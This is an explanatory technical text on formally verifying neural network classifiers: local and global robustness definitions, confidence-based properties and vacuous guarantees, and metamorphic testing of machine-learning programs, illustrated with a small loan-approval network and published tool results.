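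The 2024 method replaces each straight line with several joined pieces, which follow the curve more closely. But according to Cohen and colleagues, its solver does not handle large networks well. Their program, Super-DeepG, keeps DeepG's single lines and replaces its repeated splitting with fixed formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate in parallel. They report speedups of up to 526 times with equivalent precision. The team, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, wants to verify networks that detect runways during landing.

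### Certifying a moving camera

When a camera moves, its image of a flat surface can change in perspective as well as rotate, so parallel lines may stop being parallel. A homography is the map between two such views. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) reports the first evaluation of networks from the verification competition against these changes. It uses the verifier Venus on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and the German traffic signs of GTSRB. The table gives the percentage of cases that Venus proved robust.

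| Change | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (turning the picture in its plane), 0 to 5 degrees | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch (tilting the camera up or down), 0 to 5 degrees | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw (turning the camera sideways), 0 to 5 degrees | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Movement along x, 0 to 1 metre | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Movement along y, 0 to 1 metre | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Movement along z, 0 to 1 metre | 53 | 24 | 0 |

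On MNIST, Venus proved robustness in 61% of cases for five degrees of roll but 5% for five degrees of pitch, so a report that a network is "robust to five degrees" means little without the axis. Under the paper's assumptions, roll is a plain rotation of the picture, and movement along y is a shear, which slants the picture while keeping parallel lines parallel. These two changes have the highest percentages of proven cases on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

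The zeros for traffic signs don't establish that every sign has a counterexample, because 178 of those queries ran out of time without an answer. The zeros also reflect how long the larger networks take to check. Checking the networks took 5,324 seconds on the traffic signs (GTSRB) and 41 seconds on CIFAR-10, while bounding the transformed images took 293 seconds on GTSRB and 1,859 on CIFAR-10.

The transformed images also differ from what a moving camera would record, because the experiment fills the areas outside the original picture with black instead of showing more of the street.

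### Sets from a generative model

Nobody has a short formula for how fog or a different time of day alters a photograph. A generative model can learn such changes from examples. It is a network G that turns a short list of numbers z, called a code, into an image. If nearby codes give versions of the same scene, we can state robustness in terms of the code:

for all z: if |z − z0| ≤ ε, then argmax N(G(z)) = y.

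Here z0 is the code of the original scene. Since G is made of layers, a verifier can treat G and the classifier as one longer network, just as it does when a rotation is placed in front of the classifier.

This approach produces a set that is only as accurate as G. Suppose a generator has learned the left pixel of the two-pixel shift as 0.4 + 0.2z instead of 0.4 + 0.4z, while the right pixel is correct. At z = 0.4 it produces (0.48, 0.48), which the network rejects with f = 0.96, although the network accepts every real shift. An error in the other direction could hide a real counterexample. The radius is also hard to interpret, because a distance between codes has no unit like degrees or metres.

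### How large should the set be?

The size of the ball should come from a checkable claim about the world. Sensor noise is the simplest case, because an engineer can photograph the same scene many times and measure how much each pixel varies. But it is easy to make the ball too small. If the noise in each pixel is independent and normally distributed, a single pixel stays within three standard deviations 99.7% of the time, but all 784 pixels of an image do so only about 12% of the time. An L-infinity ball of that radius therefore misses most noisy images, while one with a radius of five standard deviations contains more than 99.9% of them.

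For an attacker, the size of the set limits how many pixels they can alter, by how much, or how large a sticker they can attach. A proof over the set covers all attackers who stay within that limit, regardless of how much they know about the network. But an attacker who doesn't need to hide has no reason to stay within a tiny ball. Stickers are especially awkward to specify. Meng and colleagues point out that a proof against one fixed pattern does not carry over to another, even one of similar size.

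A third justification is human perception. If people still recognise a car through a layer of frost, a driving system should too. This standard usually permits much larger changes than the radii in the certification literature allow, since researchers often choose those radii so that people barely notice the difference.

### Thresholds from 2,000 people

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, turned this idea into a procedure. They started with 50 image transformations from two software libraries and used a checklist of computer-vision hazards to pick out 45 that could lead to danger. Of these, 31 could vary continuously. They then kept one per hazard, which left eight: changes to RGB values, contrast and brightness, as well as defocus blur, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise.

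The settings of these transformations make poor thresholds because more brightness hides the objects in a bright picture but reveals them in a dark one. The researchers therefore measured how much each image had visibly changed. Their measure is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image. Otherwise it is 1 minus the score from an existing formula for visual quality, in which 1 means as good as the original. For example, one brightened photograph of a car had a visual change of 0.507, and a blurred version of it had 0.985.

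About 2,000 participants took part in experiments on recognising cars in transformed images. From their answers, Hu and colleagues estimated how much visual change people tolerate and wrote two requirements for each transformation. For frost, these are:

- The classifier's accuracy should not fall while the visual change is at most 0.84.
- The share of images whose predicted label stays the same should not fall while the visual change is at most 0.91.

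Of the two requirements, only the accuracy requirement needs true labels. Local robustness involves the same choice, because it can be defined against either the true label or the classifier's own prediction. The network ResNet50 failed to recognise the car in three of the eight example images, although people had no trouble with any of them. The researchers then tested 13 pretrained classifiers and report finding reliability gaps that existing methods missed.

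These requirements are weaker than local robustness in one way, because they concern averages. A classifier that is right on 90% of the original images must be right on at least 90% of the frosted ones, but it may fail on an image it got right before. The result also depends on how often each amount of frost occurs in the tests. If most test images have light frost, failures under heavy frost hardly affect the average.

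Checking the requirements involves testing rather than proof. To prove that a requirement holds for a given image, one could find the range of frost settings that keeps the image within the threshold, then run a verifier on that whole range. The thresholds come from a single task, recognising cars, and may not suit others.

### What the ISO standard requires

The international standard for this work is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023). Part 2 (24029-2) covers formal methods. Like other ISO standards, it uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

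Proving that a network still performs well on noisy inputs requires a stability property, which describes how far the output stays the same as the inputs vary over a domain. Clearly defined attributes must determine that domain, and the specification should set bounds on those attributes. The stability criterion must include at least the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected property. It must cover a whole domain, so a list of test images isn't enough. Two networks are comparable only if they perform the same task and the same objective is proved for both over the same domain.

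A bare claim that a network is "robust" would not meet these rules, but the rules do not fix the size of the perturbation set. The standard's example of a local property is that a network should classify an image of a car correctly under all rotations within 5 degrees. The rules on stability do not require a team to justify the choice of 5 degrees, and a team could meet them with a tenth of a degree as long as it stated the range.

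In June 2026, ISO/IEC still listed the first edition, from August 2023, as the published version and showed no revision. Its French catalogue page listed Part 3, on statistical methods, as a final draft awaiting approval.

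## How can robustness be required of every input?

A proof of local robustness covers only inputs near one given input. A bank that verifies its model around every past applicant still has no guarantee for a new applicant who resembles none of them. Global robustness properties cover all inputs in a stated domain, such as every applicant whose income and savings lie between 0 and 1.

### Why the simplest formula fails

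The obvious way to get a global property is to require local robustness everywhere:

for all x, x': if |x − x'| ≤ ε, then class(x) = class(x').

The small loan network violates this formula. It rejects the applicant at (0.49, 0), where f = 0.98, and accepts the one at (0.51, 0), where f = 1.02. These two applicants are 0.02 apart, so the formula is false for ε = 0.02. A smaller ε doesn't help, because we can always pick two incomes closer together on opposite sides of 0.5.

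Every useful classifier has this problem. Suppose a classifier satisfies the formula for some ε above 0, and take any two inputs a and b.

1. Draw a straight line from a to b and mark points along it, so that neighbouring points are at most ε apart. In the unit square with ε = 0.01 and L-infinity distance, 100 steps are always enough.
2. By the formula, each point has the same class as the next one.
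3. Therefore a has the same class as b.

Since a and b could be any inputs, the classifier gives the same answer everywhere.

The line from a to b might leave the domain if the domain isn't convex, but the result holds for any connected domain, which can't be divided into two parts with a gap between them. If we couldn't reach some inputs from a in steps of at most ε, a gap of at least ε would separate them from the reachable inputs, because any input within ε of a reachable input is also reachable. A connected domain has no such gap, so we can reach every input. Each step preserves the class, so every input has the class of a.

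Stored images are not a connected domain. Each pixel has only 256 brightness levels, so two different images are at least 1/255 apart in L-infinity distance. If ε is below 1/255, no image has another within ε of it, and every classifier satisfies the formula. If ε is 1/255 or more, we can turn any image into any other by changing one pixel by one level at a time, so again only a constant classifier satisfies it.

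Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, extend the formula to other perturbations, such as blackening part of an image, and state that no non-trivial classifier satisfies it for any non-trivial perturbation. This claim is too strong, because a classifier that ignores the corner pixel gives the same answer when that pixel is blackened and can still use all the others. The proof above works only if a series of permitted changes can lead from any input to any other.

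The proof also relies on equality being transitive. Researchers have avoided the problem by replacing equality with a weaker relation or by comparing fewer pairs of inputs, but each solution has a drawback.

### Limiting how far the scores can move

One solution drops the class from the formula and limits the change in the scores:

for all x, x': if |x − x'| ≤ ε, then no score differs by more than δ.

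This is the global version of standard robustness, and *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* shows how to write it for existing verifiers. A classifier can satisfy it without being constant, because small changes in its output can add up over many steps. In the loan network, 100 steps that each raise f by 0.02 lead from f = 0 at (0, 0) to f = 2 at (1, 1).

The loan network satisfies this property with δ = 2ε under the L-infinity distance. To see why, we can rewrite its formula as

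f(x1, x2) = x1 + max(x1, x2),

which gives 2·x1 when x1 is at least x2 and x1 + x2 otherwise, as before. If neither input moves by more than ε, then x1 changes by at most ε, and so does the larger of x1 and x2. Their sum changes by at most 2ε. The score for "reject" is always 1.

This property allows the class to change. The applicants at (0.49, 0) and (0.51, 0) satisfy it, although one gets a loan and the other doesn't. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object to definitions based on output change for this reason.

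But the limit does restrict where the class can change. No applicant with |f − 1| above 2ε can get a different answer, by the same reasoning as for Lipschitz certificates. The remaining applicants form a band around the decision boundary that takes up about 3% of the square for ε = 0.01 and 28% for ε = 0.1.

### Letting the classifier abstain

In 2021, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson gave the classifier an extra answer, "abstain". Two nearby inputs must get the same class unless the classifier abstains on at least one of them. According to *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, the classifier abstains when the gap between its two highest probabilities is below a threshold determined by the network's Lipschitz constants.

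The loan network could abstain whenever |f − 1| is at most 2ε. The value of f for any accepted applicant would then be more than 4ε above that for any rejected one, so the two applicants would be more than 2ε apart. Any chain of small steps between them would have to include applicants on whom the network abstains.

The drawback is that some inputs get no answer. If applicants were spread evenly over the square, the bank would have to decide 28% of cases some other way for ε = 0.1. A classifier that always abstains also satisfies the property, so a proof means little unless we know what share of realistic inputs get an answer. On the other hand, *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* points out that an abstaining classifier need not be robust on images of pure noise, which may suit some applications better.

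### Comparing only within categories

Some verifiers group inputs by their categorical features, such as employment status, and compare only inputs in the same group. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* criticises this approach as a definition of robustness. The simple formula still applies within each group, so changing continuous features can never change the class. A bank that used income, savings and employment status would have to give all employed applicants the same answer, regardless of income. The approach also misses counterexamples whose two inputs belong to different groups. Its use is therefore limited to global fairness, which concerns the effect of features such as gender.

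### Requiring confidence

The same paper proposed in 2024 to protect only inputs that the network classifies with high confidence, where confidence is the highest softmax value:

for all x, x': if |x − x'| ≤ ε and conf(x) > κ, then class(x) = class(x').

At a decision boundary, two classes tie for the highest score, so neither can have a softmax value above 0.5. A threshold κ of 0.5 or more therefore excludes the boundary. The network satisfies the property if, for every input with confidence above κ, all inputs within a distance of ε have the same class. Users can also set a separate tolerance for each feature, for example to allow small differences in income but none in the number of children.

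In the loan network, the confidence exceeds κ exactly when |f − 1| exceeds ln(κ/(1 − κ)). For ε = 0.1, the class can't change when |f − 1| is above 0.2, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.55. The network therefore satisfies the property for ε = 0.1 and κ = 0.55.

With κ = 0.53, the network doesn't satisfy the robustness property. It accepts the applicant at (0.57, 0), where f = 1.14, with a confidence of about 0.535. It rejects the applicant at (0.47, 0), which is 0.1 away and has f = 0.94, with a confidence of about 0.515.

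Athavale and colleagues consider this definition too strict, because it forbids changes to an answer that nobody would trust. Their symmetric version (2026) requires both inputs to be confident:

for all x, x': if |x − x'| ≤ ε, conf(x) > κ and conf(x') > κ, then class(x) = class(x').

The pair above no longer counts as a violation, because the rejection has a confidence below 0.53. In fact, the loan network satisfies the symmetric version for ε = 0.1 and κ = 0.53, because a confident acceptance and a confident rejection would differ in f by more than 0.24, and a change of 0.1 in the inputs can change f by at most 0.2.

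Any network that satisfies the original version also satisfies the symmetric one with the same ε and the same or a higher threshold, but the converse does not hold. Whether the weaker guarantee is enough depends on what happens to low-confidence answers. If a bank employee reviews them, someone will check the rejection of the applicant at (0.47, 0). If the software sends out the rejection automatically, the symmetric property does not protect that applicant.

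### Finding the smallest safe margin

The right confidence threshold is hard to know in advance, so Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compute it. They measure confidence by the margin between the two highest scores and look for the smallest margin above which no permitted change can alter the class, called the minimal globally robust bound. Their program, VHAGaR, computes this bound separately for each class and handles L-infinity changes, changes in brightness and contrast, translation, rotation, and two kinds of change to a square patch.

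We can find this bound by hand for a simple case. Let x1 and x2 be two neighbouring pixels again, and let the change blacken the right one, so that x2 becomes 0 and f becomes 2·x1. Blackening never raises f, so a rejected picture stays rejected, and any positive margin is safe for "reject". An accepted picture changes class if x1 is at most 0.5. Among these pictures, (0.5, 1) has the highest f, at 1.5, and blackening lowers it to 1, which means "reject". Its margin before the change is 0.5, so "accept" is safe only for margins above 0.5. The largest possible margin is 1, at f = 2.

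Like other verifiers, VHAGaR searches for counterexamples. It looks for the largest margin at which some image still changes class, using one copy of the network for the original image and another for the altered image. Each failure it finds raises a lower bound on this margin, and each proof that no image changes class above a given margin reduces an upper bound. A user who stops it early still learns that every margin above the upper bound is safe and that the lower bound is unsafe, but not whether the margins in between are safe.

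There can also be a separate bound for each wrong answer, since confusing a dog with a cat may matter less than confusing it with a truck. In one network for handwritten digits, blackening a 5-by-5 square could not turn a "5" into a "4" if the margin was above 2. To rule out a change to "0", the margin had to be above 13.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compared VHAGaR with Marabou, which they extended to search for the same bound. With three hours per problem, the average gap between the lower and upper bounds was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou. These averages appear to be in raw score units, and the largest possible margin ranges from 3.3 to 147 across the networks, so networks with large scores dominate them. The comparison also exaggerates Marabou's gap. In the main results, all of Marabou's upper bounds are higher than the largest margin the network can produce, and we could replace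 them with that margin without running a verifier. Even with that replacement, Marabou would be far behind. On the largest network, its lower bounds were mostly 0 or 1% of the largest possible margin, whereas VHAGaR's two bounds were never more than 4 percentage points apart.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also tried sampling. They looked for failures around 70,000 images from each dataset and took the largest margin at which one occurred. VHAGaR's lower bounds were 9.2 times higher on average, so failures exist at much larger margins than sampling found. However, VHAGaR searches all possible images, many of which are noise.

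### How large a network can be

Athavale and colleagues built a tool called TwoSafe for both versions of the confidence property. It computes bounds on the outputs for two nearby inputs and also on the difference between them, which is much tighter than subtracting one set of bounds from the other. They tested it on several networks, including

- a classifier of particles for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, with 80 ReLU neurons and five classes;
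- ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision avoidance network, with 300;
- a network that recognises human activities such as walking from 561 sensor values, with 500.

The table shows a selection of their results with a time limit of two hours.

| Network | ε | κ | Original property | Symmetric property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.001 | 0.8 | No answer in time | Proved in 58 seconds |
| Particles | 0.001 | 0.9 | Proved in 0.7 seconds | Proved in 38 seconds |
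| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.6 | No answer in time | Proved in 6,914 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.99 | Proved in 182 seconds | Proved in 146 seconds |
| Activities | 0.001 | 0.6 | Proved in 1.4 seconds | Proved in 11 seconds |
| Activities | 0.01 | 0.6 | Out of memory | Counterexample in 11 seconds |
| Activities | 0.01 | 0.9 | No answer in time | Proved in 11 seconds |

The counterexample for the activity network consists of two nearby inputs with different classes, both with confidence above 0.6. It therefore also violates the original property, which resolves the case in which TwoSafe ran out of memory.

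Athavale and colleagues say that the 2024 method had reached only 15 ReLU neurons, although the paper that introduced it mentions networks of up to 50 neurons. The method approximates softmax, with an error that grows with the number of classes. The error is almost zero with two classes, but Athavale and colleagues put it at up to 0.40 with five. On the particle network, the older tool reported false counterexamples.

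The number of neurons is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify, though. TwoSafe proved properties of the 500-neuron activity network in seconds, while some proofs for the 300-neuron ACAS Xu network took almost two hours. The activity network has fewer layers, and its training penalised large weights, which is known to help verification. VHAGaR had already analysed a 2,077-neuron network in 2024, for a property based on margins instead of softmax values. Athavale and colleagues do not compare TwoSafe with VHAGaR.

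Global robustness also has to be defined over a specific domain of inputs. For the activity network, the proofs cover every combination of sensor values in the normalised range from −1 to 1, and ε = 0.01 is 1/200 of that range. For ACAS Xu, the proofs cover a box in which three of the five inputs vary by only 0.05 to 0.08, so most flight situations lie outside it.

### Guarantees that cover no input

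A property of the form "if the confidence is above κ, then ..." is vacuously true of every network whose confidence never exceeds κ.

In the loan network, for example, f lies between 0 and 2, so |f − 1| is at most 1 and the confidence never exceeds 0.731. For κ = 0.75, the network therefore satisfies both versions of the confidence property for every ε, even one that covers the whole square. A verifier would report success, but the bank would have no guarantee for any applicant.

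The result also depends on the scale of the scores. If we multiply both scores of the loan network by 10, it makes the same decisions, but its confidence reaches 0.9999. The rescaled network violates the original property for ε = 0.1 and κ = 0.75, because it accepts the applicant at (0.56, 0) with a confidence of 0.77 and rejects the one at (0.46, 0).

*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* acknowledges the problem but argues that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway, and that reducing the mismatch between confidence and accuracy is a separate field of research. This doesn't help someone who has to interpret a proof, as the paper's results show. It tested a network that classifies bank customers as good or bad credit risks, found counterexamples for confidence thresholds below 0.7, and concluded that the network is robust "for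 all input distances" when the confidence is at least 0.75.

If the guarantee covers distances that span the whole domain, it is vacuous. A customer classified with confidence above 0.75 would need to have the same class as every other customer, but the counterexamples show that the network assigns both classes, so no such customer can exist. The largest distance in the experiment was 1.0, and whether that spans the domain depends on the scale of the features.

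The paper also reports that two other networks are robust for confidence values above 0.5. One predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the other whether a law student will pass the bar exam. Both have two classes, so their confidence is never below 0.5, and this threshold excludes only exact ties. If the property holds for every threshold above 0.5, it is almost equivalent to the simplest formula, and each network must give a single answer throughout any connected part of its domain. Confident inputs may exist in this case, but the guarantee is just as uninformative.

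The basic test for a vacuous guarantee is to look for one input with a confidence above κ. Each candidate requires only one run of the network, so the test takes far less computation than the proof. TwoSafe tries the centres of the regions it analyses, and Athavale and colleagues report that this found a confident input for every network except ACAS Xu. The ACAS Xu proofs in the table may therefore be vacuous. If no candidate's confidence exceeds κ, a verifier can compute the network's highest confidence anywhere in the domain.

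A violation of the symmetric property requires two confident inputs of different classes, so the property is trivially true if only one class ever reaches the threshold. The test should therefore look for confident inputs in at least two classes.

A guarantee can pass these tests and still cover no realistic input. To help readers check this, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen report the highest margin among the images in the dataset. For one of their digit networks, with 550 neurons, this was 30% of the largest margin the network can produce. The table gives the smallest safe margin on the same scale. All figures are averages over pairs of classes. Where the averages of VHAGaR's lower and upper bounds differ, the table shows them as a range.

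| Change to the image | Smallest safe margin |
|---|---|
| Blackening a 5-by-5 square in the corner | 9% |
| L-infinity radius 0.05 | 23–44% |
| Blackening a 9-by-9 square from the centre | 36% |
| L-infinity radius 0.1 | 49–59% |
| Rotation by 10 degrees | 80–81% |
| Shift by 1 to 3 pixels in both directions | 93% |

Only the corner square has a safe margin clearly below 30%. It is unclear whether the radius of 0.05 does too. For the other four changes, even the most confident digit in the dataset falls short of the safe margin on average, so the guarantee applies mainly to images unlike those the network is meant to read. Realistic images have no precise definition, so a formula can't specify them, but one can run the network on a test set and report the share of inputs above the threshold along with the proof.

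## What is a metamorphic relation, and what does a violation show?

Global robustness compares a classifier's outputs on two nearby inputs. A metamorphic relation compares its outputs on inputs related in any specified way, such as a photograph and its blurred copy, or two applicants who differ only in income. The idea comes from software testing, where it is used to test programs whose correct outputs are hard to determine, a problem that classifiers share.

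### Testing without knowing the right answer

A test oracle is a way to decide whether a program's output is correct. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, pointed out that programs often lack one, although ordinary testing assumes it exists. Their main example is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. It is easy to check that the path exists, but in a large network it is hard to check that no shorter path exists.

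If every connection works in both directions, the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A. Chen and colleagues describe a faulty program that returns a distance of 34 for one pair of points. A tester can expose the fault through further runs, including the same trip in reverse, without knowing the true distance.

They also wanted to use tests that a program had passed. For instance, a faulty search program correctly finds the number 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. A follow-up search for the neighbouring numbers, 18 and 40, finds neither, which shows that the program skips entries.

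Classifiers have no oracle for new inputs, because people use them to get answers they don't already have. A wrong answer doesn't prove there is a programming fault, because a correctly programmed classifier also makes mistakes. Xie, Ho and colleagues therefore defined eleven metamorphic relations for classification programs in *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing* (2011). *A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing of Machine Learning Programs* (Sherin, Khan and Iqbal, 2019) describes metamorphic testing as the most popular technique for testing machine-learning programs.

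### The formula

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NOETHER*, define a metamorphic relation as an implication from a relation between inputs to a relation between outputs:

for all x1, ..., xn: if R_in(x1, ..., xn), then R_out(f(x1), ..., f(xn)).

The tester constructs follow-up inputs from one or more source inputs so that R_in holds. If R_out then fails, the metamorphic relation is violated. Global robustness is the case where n is 2, R_in is |x − x'| ≤ ε, and R_out is "the two classes are equal".

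Since a violation involves n runs, a metamorphic relation is a k-safety property with k = n, where n is at least 2.

In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition that allows any relation over the inputs and outputs together, so a follow-up input can depend on an earlier output. For example, a tester can take the shortest path a program returns from A to B, choose a point C on it, and then check that the shortest distances from A to C and from C to B add up to the distance from A to B.

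### Same class, a stated direction or a different class

Relations for classifiers differ in what they require of the outputs. The small loan network satisfies one of each kind:

| Required output | Relation | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Same class | If savings change but never exceed income, the answer stays the same | f is 2·x1, which doesn't depend on savings |
| Change in a stated direction | If savings rise and income stays the same, an accepted applicant stays accepted | f never falls when x2 rises |
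| Different class | If an accepted applicant's income and savings both halve, the answer becomes "reject" | f halves too, and half of at most 2 is at most 1 |

A network that accepts everyone would satisfy the first two relations in the table but not the third. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* makes the same point about arithmetic problems, where a model that has memorised an answer passes every test in which the answer should stay the same and fails when it should change. But a network that rejects everyone satisfies all three relations, because the third applies only to accepted applicants.

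### Relations that an algorithm must satisfy

Some relations follow from the definition of the algorithm. Xie and colleagues call these necessary properties. A violation of one means the program does not implement the algorithm correctly.

One of the algorithms they studied is k-nearest neighbours. It stores the training examples, finds the k examples closest to a new input and returns the most common class among them. Suppose a bank uses it with k = 1 and has two past applicants, one accepted at (0.9, 0.5) and one rejected at (0.3, 0.2). A new applicant has income 0.8 and savings 0.3. The squared distances are

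- to the accepted applicant: 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05
- to the rejected applicant: 0.5² + 0.1² = 0.26

The accepted applicant is closer, so the answer is "accept". If we put savings before income in all three records, each sum has the same terms in a different order. The distances don't change, so a correct program must give the same answer. This holds for any number of features and any k, except that adding many terms in a different order can change the rounding, which can change the answer when two distances are nearly equal.

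Xie and colleagues put small faults into Weka, a machine-learning package, to test whether the relations would detect them. One fault made the program keep only the last term of the distance instead of summing them all. In the bank example, the program would then compare savings alone, get squared distances of 0.04 and 0.01, and reject the applicant. With the columns swapped, it would compare income alone, get 0.01 and 0.25, and accept the applicant. Because the two answers differ, the code must be wrong.

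Measuring accuracy is a poor way to find such faults. On the easiest of three kinds of simulated data, the program with this fault had an error rate of 1.55%, compared with 0.06% for the original, but 1.55% is low enough to look fine. Another faulty version had exactly the same error rates as the original on all three kinds, but testing two relations that involve removing training data exposed the fault.

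*Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (2018) tests similar relations on another algorithm, a support vector machine that classifies handwritten digits. Support vector machines separate classes by a boundary with a wide margin. Reordering the pixels in all images, or reordering the training images, must leave both the class and its score unchanged.

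Whether a relation is necessary can depend on its exact wording. One of the eleven relations replaces each value x with kx + b in any subset of the features. Xie and colleagues list it as necessary for nearest neighbours, but their proof covers only the case where every feature changes. If the bank multiplies only savings by 10, the squared distances become 4.01 and 1.25, and a correct program switches from "accept" to "reject". The relation would hold for a program that first rescales every feature to the same range.

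### Relations that a user expects

A correct k-nearest neighbours program can give unexpected answers when the classes are renamed, though this change seems as harmless as reordering the features. If classes 0 and 1 are swapped throughout the training data, a user would expect every answer of 0 to become 1, but some may not.

In an example from Xie and colleagues, k is 3 and the three nearest neighbours belong to classes 0, 1 and 2. Each class gets one vote, and Weka breaks the tie by returning the first, class 0. After classes 0 and 1 swap labels, the vote is still tied, so Weka returns 0 again instead of the expected 1. Xie and colleagues don't count this as a defect, because the program has to break ties somehow. With k = 1 and no two examples at the same distance, ties can't occur and the relation becomes necessary.

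The distinction is less clear for naive Bayes, the other algorithm they tested. It estimates the probability of each class from how common the class is and how well each feature fits it. Here they treat the renaming relation as necessary, so they count Weka's rule of returning the first tied class as a defect. They also object to Laplace smoothing, which adds 1 to the count of every class. With eight training examples and six classes, a class with no examples gets a share of 1/14 instead of 0. This violated another necessary relation, that adding a feature with the same value in every example should change nothing. But programmers use Laplace smoothing on purpose, and it is a standard technique. The violation proves that Weka departs from the textbook formula, but people can disagree about whether that is a fault.

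*A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) describes the two uses as verification, which looks for faults in the program, and validation, which compares its behaviour with what the user expects.

Most relations about a trained neural network's decisions are of the expected kind, because the weights come from data and the training algorithm does not guarantee that a particular relation will hold. Suppose we expect the loan network to give the same answer when an applicant's income and savings are swapped. It accepts the applicant at (0.6, 0), where f = 1.2, and rejects the one at (0, 0.6), where f = 0.6. The relation is false, even though the network computes f correctly in both cases.

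This failure is also common. The answer changes whenever the larger value is above 0.5 and the two values add up to at most 1, which is true of a quarter of the square. Ten random tests would miss it only about 6% of the time.

The violation shows that the bank's network gives more weight to income than to savings, which may be what the bank wants. If x1 and x2 were the incomes of two people applying together, their order should not matter, and the same violation would be a good reason to retrain the network.

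This relation differs from the one in the nearest-neighbour example, which swaps the feature columns in the training data as well as in the new applicant's values. Swapping only the applicant's values, from (0.8, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.8), changes the squared distances to 0.45 and 0.36, and even a correct nearest-neighbour program then gives a different answer.

Zheng and colleagues define every metamorphic relation as a necessary condition whose violation indicates a fault. But one of their examples, that a model should give "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" the same sentiment label, is based on what people want the model to do rather than on how any algorithm works. They describe a violation more cautiously, as a potential reliability issue.

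Because expected relations can have exceptions, testers sometimes tolerate some violations. *From Principles to Practice* tested four relations on a model that analyses satellite images of land, using 5,000 pairs of inputs for each. One relation passed although 9.1% of its pairs violated it. The most frequently violated relation, which ties the output to a standard vegetation index, failed in 47.2% of cases even though the model's overall accuracy was high. Retraining on altered data and correcting the model's output afterwards reduced the overall violation rate from 24.1% to 3.8%. The correction for the vegetation relation is a fixed rule applied to the output, so the improvement does not mean that the model learned the relation.

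### How many coding faults do relations find?

Xie and colleagues inserted 24 usable faults into Weka's nearest-neighbour code, and the relations detected 19 of them. For naive Bayes, the relations detected 20 of 26 faults. Some of the missed faults were in code that the tests never ran.

*Fault Detection Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations Developed for Testing Supervised Classifiers* (Saha and Kanewala, 2019) repeated the nearest-neighbour experiment on the same version of Weka with 709 faults, all in code that the tests ran. The same eleven relations detected only 105 (14.8%). Saha and Kanewala think the earlier study used too narrow a selection of fault types.

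The number of tests may also have contributed. Xie and colleagues used 300 random source inputs, whereas Saha and Kanewala mention ten per relation for at least part of their experiment. In the earlier study, some relations exposed a fault in only 2% of tests, and ten tests would miss such a fault 82% of the time. Even so, a program can satisfy all eleven relations in testing and still contain many faults.

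### Writing a relation in NOMOS

Christakis and colleagues wrote their 30 properties in NOMOS, a language they designed for k-safety properties of machine-learning models. A NOMOS specification has a precondition and a postcondition, with ordinary Python code between them that calls the model. One example concerns COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will commit another crime. The property is that, all else being equal, a person with more felonies should not get a lower risk rating.

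| Line | Effect |
|---|---|
| `input x1;` | Takes one person's record as the source input |
| `var v1 := getFeat(x1, 1);` | Reads feature 1, the number of felonies |
| `var v2 := v1 + randInt(1, 10);` | Adds a random number from 1 to 10 |
| `var x2 := setFeat(x1, 1, v2);` | Creates the follow-up input, a copy of the record with the higher number |
| `requires v2 <= 20;` | States the precondition, which keeps the number realistic |
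| `output d1;` and `output d2;` | Declare the two results |
| `d1 = predict(x1)` and `d2 = predict(x2)` | Call the model on each record |
| `ensures d1 <= d2;` | States the postcondition, where 0 is low risk, 1 is medium and 2 is high |

As a formula, this is:

for all records x and all whole numbers n from 1 to 10: if felonies(x) + n ≤ 20, then risk(x) ≤ risk(x with n more felonies).

NOMOS translates the specification into a test harness, a Python program that runs the tests. The harness

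1. picks a random record from the test set and builds the second record from it;
2. starts again if the precondition fails, without counting this as a test;
3. calls the model on both records;
4. saves the pair as a bug if the postcondition fails, unless it has already saved the same pair.

It repeats these steps until it has run 5,000 tests.

Other specifications in NOMOS are less regular. For hotel reviews, the harness takes two source reviews and builds a third by adding the complaints from the second to those in the first. It then runs the model on only the first and third, so the relation has three inputs but needs two runs. For handwritten digits, the postcondition is itself an implication. If the model classifies a blurred image correctly, it must also classify the sharp original correctly.

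The table gives the results for each model. The bug counts are averages over ten repetitions. The last column shows the counts adjusted for the number of tests, since some models had more properties than others.

| Dataset | Model | Properties tested | Properties violated | Distinct bugs | Bugs per 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Neural network | 12 | 7 | 960.0 | 16 |
| COMPAS | Decision tree | 12 | 6 | 294.8 | 5 |
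| German credit applications | Neural network | 10 | 6 | 295.2 | 6 |
| German credit applications | Decision tree | 10 | 6 | 286.9 | 6 |
| Handwritten digits | Neural network | 1 | 1 | 22.4 | 4 |
| Spoken commands | Neural network | 1 | 1 | 14.2 | 3 |
| Hotel reviews | Neural network | 4 | 4 | 3,288.0 | 164 |
| Moon landing | Learned control policy | 2 | 2 | 3,459.0 | 346 |

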